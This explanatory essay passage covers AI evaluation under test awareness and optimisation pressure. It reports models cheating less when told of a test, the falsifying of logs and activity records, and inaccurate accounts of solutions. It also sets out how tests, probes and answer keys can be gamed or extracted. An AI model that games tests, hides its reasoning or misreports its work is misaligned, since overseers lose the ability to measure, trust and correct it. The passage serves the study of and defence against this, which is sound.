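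Some models seem to behave better when told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, testers who relied on the 7% figure would underestimate the cheating nearly fivefold.

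A model can start reasoning about tests without developers teaching it about them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI examined the training of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. One stage of that training was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A likely reason is that working out how a grader will score an answer helps a model earn reward on many kinds of task.

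Later training made this reasoning harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while for earlier models the figure was six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

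### Getting a model to report what it knows

If a model's network contains the information that an answer is wrong, evaluators could get around these difficulties by extracting that information. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of how to extract it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and plans by predicting what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have had to predict the theft to predict the picture, but a person watching the video would still see a diamond.

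Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct training answers only when they can tell what happened. Two kinds of reporter would match those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

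If people label 10,000 training cases without a mistake, both reporters score 100%, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the direct translator scores 99%, but the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%. Training would then favour the human simulator, which fails in the cases where people most need help.

The 2021 report looks for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would produce a human simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely, because the builder wants a method that works even in the worst case. Some of the rounds go roughly like this:

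| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Label the training cases very carefully | The human simulator gets all of those cases right too |
| Give the labellers AI assistants so that they can judge harder cases | The reporter simulates the assisted labellers, who still miss things the AI has worked out |
| Prefer the simplest reporter | Translating the AI's concepts into human ones is more complicated than simulating a person |
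| Prefer the reporter that needs the least computation | Translating takes more computation than simulating |
| Penalise answers that contradict one another | The simulated person has consistent but false beliefs |

Each counterexample shows only that a method could fail. A builder might reasonably use a method that works in most realistic cases, especially if nobody finds one that works in all of them. But a language model trained on human writing has plenty of material for learning what people would conclude. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests of contrast-consistent search, the probes that reported Alice's opinion of a movie behaved much like human simulators.

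In a more encouraging experiment from 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes of the models' activations could often recover the right answer even when the name was present. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew the right answers.

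Natural errors may be harder to detect than planted ones. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected planted flaws with a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%. On their own models' misleading outputs, it did no better than chance. The models may have represented those errors in a form the probe could not read, or they may have had no internal record of which answers were wrong, in which case no probe would help. The second explanation is a real possibility for the Indus seals, where a model may have only the same inscriptions and theories that scholars have.

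Developers have started to examine models' internal states for evaluation awareness that the models don't mention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each test transcript, and a judge rated the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the ratings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't show whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

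Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model until such probe readings disappear may only make it better at avoiding detection, as may training against its written reasoning. A probe is therefore more trustworthy if developers use it only to check a model and never to train it.

### Which tests an adapting model could still pass

A pass rate measured on ordinary wrong answers is an average over those answers. Once a system has optimised against the test, it matters more whether any wrong answer can pass and how hard such an answer is to find. The table applies this to the main kinds of test.

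| Test | How a system could pass with wrong answers | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control | Refuse to read anything that looks scrambled | Control texts that look like real ones |
| Known-answer test | Memorise the answers, or take care only with solved problems | Unpublished answers to questions that look unsolved |
| Consistency check | Learn a consistent set of false answers | Rules that played no part in training |
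| Shuffle test | Learn clues to the order, such as boat noise | New recordings without those clues |
| Agreement between solvers | Learn the answer the others are likely to give | Solvers with different training and different evidence |
| Debate | Learn arguments that mislead the judge | A strong critic, and facts the judge can look up |
| Formal proof | Exploit a loophole in the statement or a bug in the checker | Careful reading of the statement, and a second checker |
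| Held-out evidence | Adjust the claim after each score | New evidence for every attempt |
| Intervention test | Cause the expected response in some other way | Control treatments, and measurements by someone else |

A model can easily defeat the negative control if it can recognise it. A model that refused to read scrambled seals but read the real ones freely would seem to pass, even if it could read the real ones equally well in Tamil, Japanese or Quechua. Swapping the target language is harder to evade, provided the model doesn't know which language the tester favours.

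Formal proof holds up best, because a proof that the checker accepts is valid however hard the system searched for it. But training on the checker's verdict makes loopholes more dangerous. If one statement in a thousand is so badly worded that it can be proved for a trivial reason, a mathematician might never notice the flaw, but a system rewarded for every accepted proof will probably find it.

Held-out evidence is also strong, but only the first time it is used. Suppose a hidden answer key holds 100 yes-or-no results, and a system sees its score after each attempt. It can start with random guesses, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 attempts, it will know the whole key without having learned anything about the subject.

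If the testers reveal only whether each attempt passed, the evidence wears out more slowly. Let p be the chance that a wrong claim fixed in advance would pass. After the system has seen k verdicts based on the same evidence, the chance that its next wrong claim passes is at most

**2ᵏ × p**

This holds because k yes-or-no verdicts have only 2ᵏ possible outcomes, so they can lead the system to at most 2ᵏ different claims. The match between the Linear B values and the drawings on the tripod tablet had about a 1 in 125,000 chance of arising by luck. If Ventris had been able to revise his values after each of ten verdicts on that tablet, the upper limit on that chance would have risen to about 1 in 120. After 17 verdicts, the limit would have exceeded 1 and so provided no guarantee. The organisers of the protein-folding contest avoid the problem by collecting new proteins for each round.

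Developers can measure how far a system has adapted to a test by preparing two similar tests and training on only one. If the pass rate rises from 20% to 80% on the training test but only from 20% to 25% on the other, the system has mostly learned to pass the training test. Paleka and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they adjusted forecasts to satisfy some consistency rules and found no reliable improvement on other rules. The second test has to stay secret so that it doesn't end up in the training data.

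A model can recognise a test by its style even when the questions are secret. Deployment Simulation builds tests from the openings of real conversations, and OpenAI's comparison with traditional evaluations suggests that this significantly reduces evaluation awareness. Scientists could do something similar by mixing questions they have already answered, but not published, with ones they are still working on. A question about how bacteria exchange DNA looks much the same whether or not scientists already know the answer.

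Testers also have to keep the model from influencing the measurement. Suppose researchers rewarded a system whenever whales reacted to its synthetic codas. The system could learn to frighten the whales by imitating killer whales, without ever producing a meaningful coda. Control calls and a narrowly defined response would catch that. In a laboratory, the system that proposed a drug should not be the only one to analyse the results, even when nobody suspects deception. Robin's analysis of ripasudil, for example, found a much larger effect than a human analysis of the same data.

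AI agents have sometimes interfered with the records of their own work. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own activity logs, according to 凤凰网科技, although an outside evaluator found no evidence that they had successfully falsified their reasoning. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered. The model's account was so convincing that the graders' accusations of cheating looked like false alarms until peralice compared the account with the code.
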